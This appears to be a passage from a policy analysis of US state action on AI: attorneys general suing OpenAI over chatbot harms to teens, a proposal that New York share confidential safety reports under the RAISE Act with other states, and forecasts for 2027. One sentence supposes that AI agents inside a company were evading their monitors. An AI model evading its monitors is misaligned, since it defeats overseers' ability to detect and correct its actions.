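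The October suits are politically unusual because eight of the eleven attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, although a Republican president has spent a year attacking state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing preemption and asked to keep the power to use existing laws as well as to try new approaches, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Most of those now suing are using existing laws, so their position is more consistent than it looks.

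### Sharing confidential safety reports

Most state attorneys general will not receive incident reports or internal-use summaries because their states have no law requiring them. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to do this because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, and state bank regulators have exchanged confidential material for years. One such system, the State Examination System, lets several states examine a company together.

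The RAISE Act already allows DIGIT to send reports to other government bodies, so no new legislation would be needed. Companies would still file their reports with DIGIT, which would consider the risks to trade secrets and security, remove what it had to, and put the rest on the platform. Only approved officials in other states could open the reports there. An official in Iowa could then learn that AI agents inside a company had been evading their monitors, months before the company chose to publish anything.

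The arrangement would first need a written agreement. New York exempts these reports from its own public records law, but a court in another state would apply that state's law to a copy held there. Banking officials, who use the platform now, would need a lawful way to pass a report to their attorney general. Sharing the reports with more people would also increase the risk of a leak.

Companies would probably dislike having their reports shared with other states, since a report filed in New York could help start a lawsuit in Arkansas. New York could sensibly begin by sharing with California and Illinois, which have their own frontier laws and could compare what the same company told each state.

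### What to expect in 2027

States will almost certainly file more chatbot suits. Thirty-nine states, including New York, had not sued OpenAI by mid-November, and any that decide to sue can copy much of an existing complaint. Similar suits can also bring large settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved nearly every state's claims over social media and children.

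The Meta case also suggests that there will be few results in 2027. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, so the money took almost three years to arrive. At that pace, the October suits would end in 2029. OpenAI could settle sooner, and it might prefer one agreement with many states to a dozen trials.

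A lawsuit for penalties under the frontier laws in 2027 seems somewhat less likely than not. SB 53 has apparently produced none so far, and New York's unit is still hiring. A lawsuit would most likely come about because a company failed to register in New York, or because a worker brought a state clear proof of a broken promise. Another incident as bad as the July break-in would also make one more likely, though the state concerned might again find its general laws easier to use.

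Congress could override the state frontier laws altogether, and OpenAI has proposed a way to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's June 2026 blueprint, which would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The chatbot suits would mostly survive, because the leading bills do not preempt general consumer law.

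Eight of the eleven states suing OpenAI chose an attorney general in November 2026, and a new attorney general can narrow or drop a predecessor's case. A San Francisco judge's first ruling on whether Bonta's nuisance claim can go ahead may matter more than these elections. If it can, other states will have a way to sue over dangerous AI testing without passing a frontier law. The lawyers who filed nearly the same complaint in eight states have already shown how quickly a legal theory can spread.
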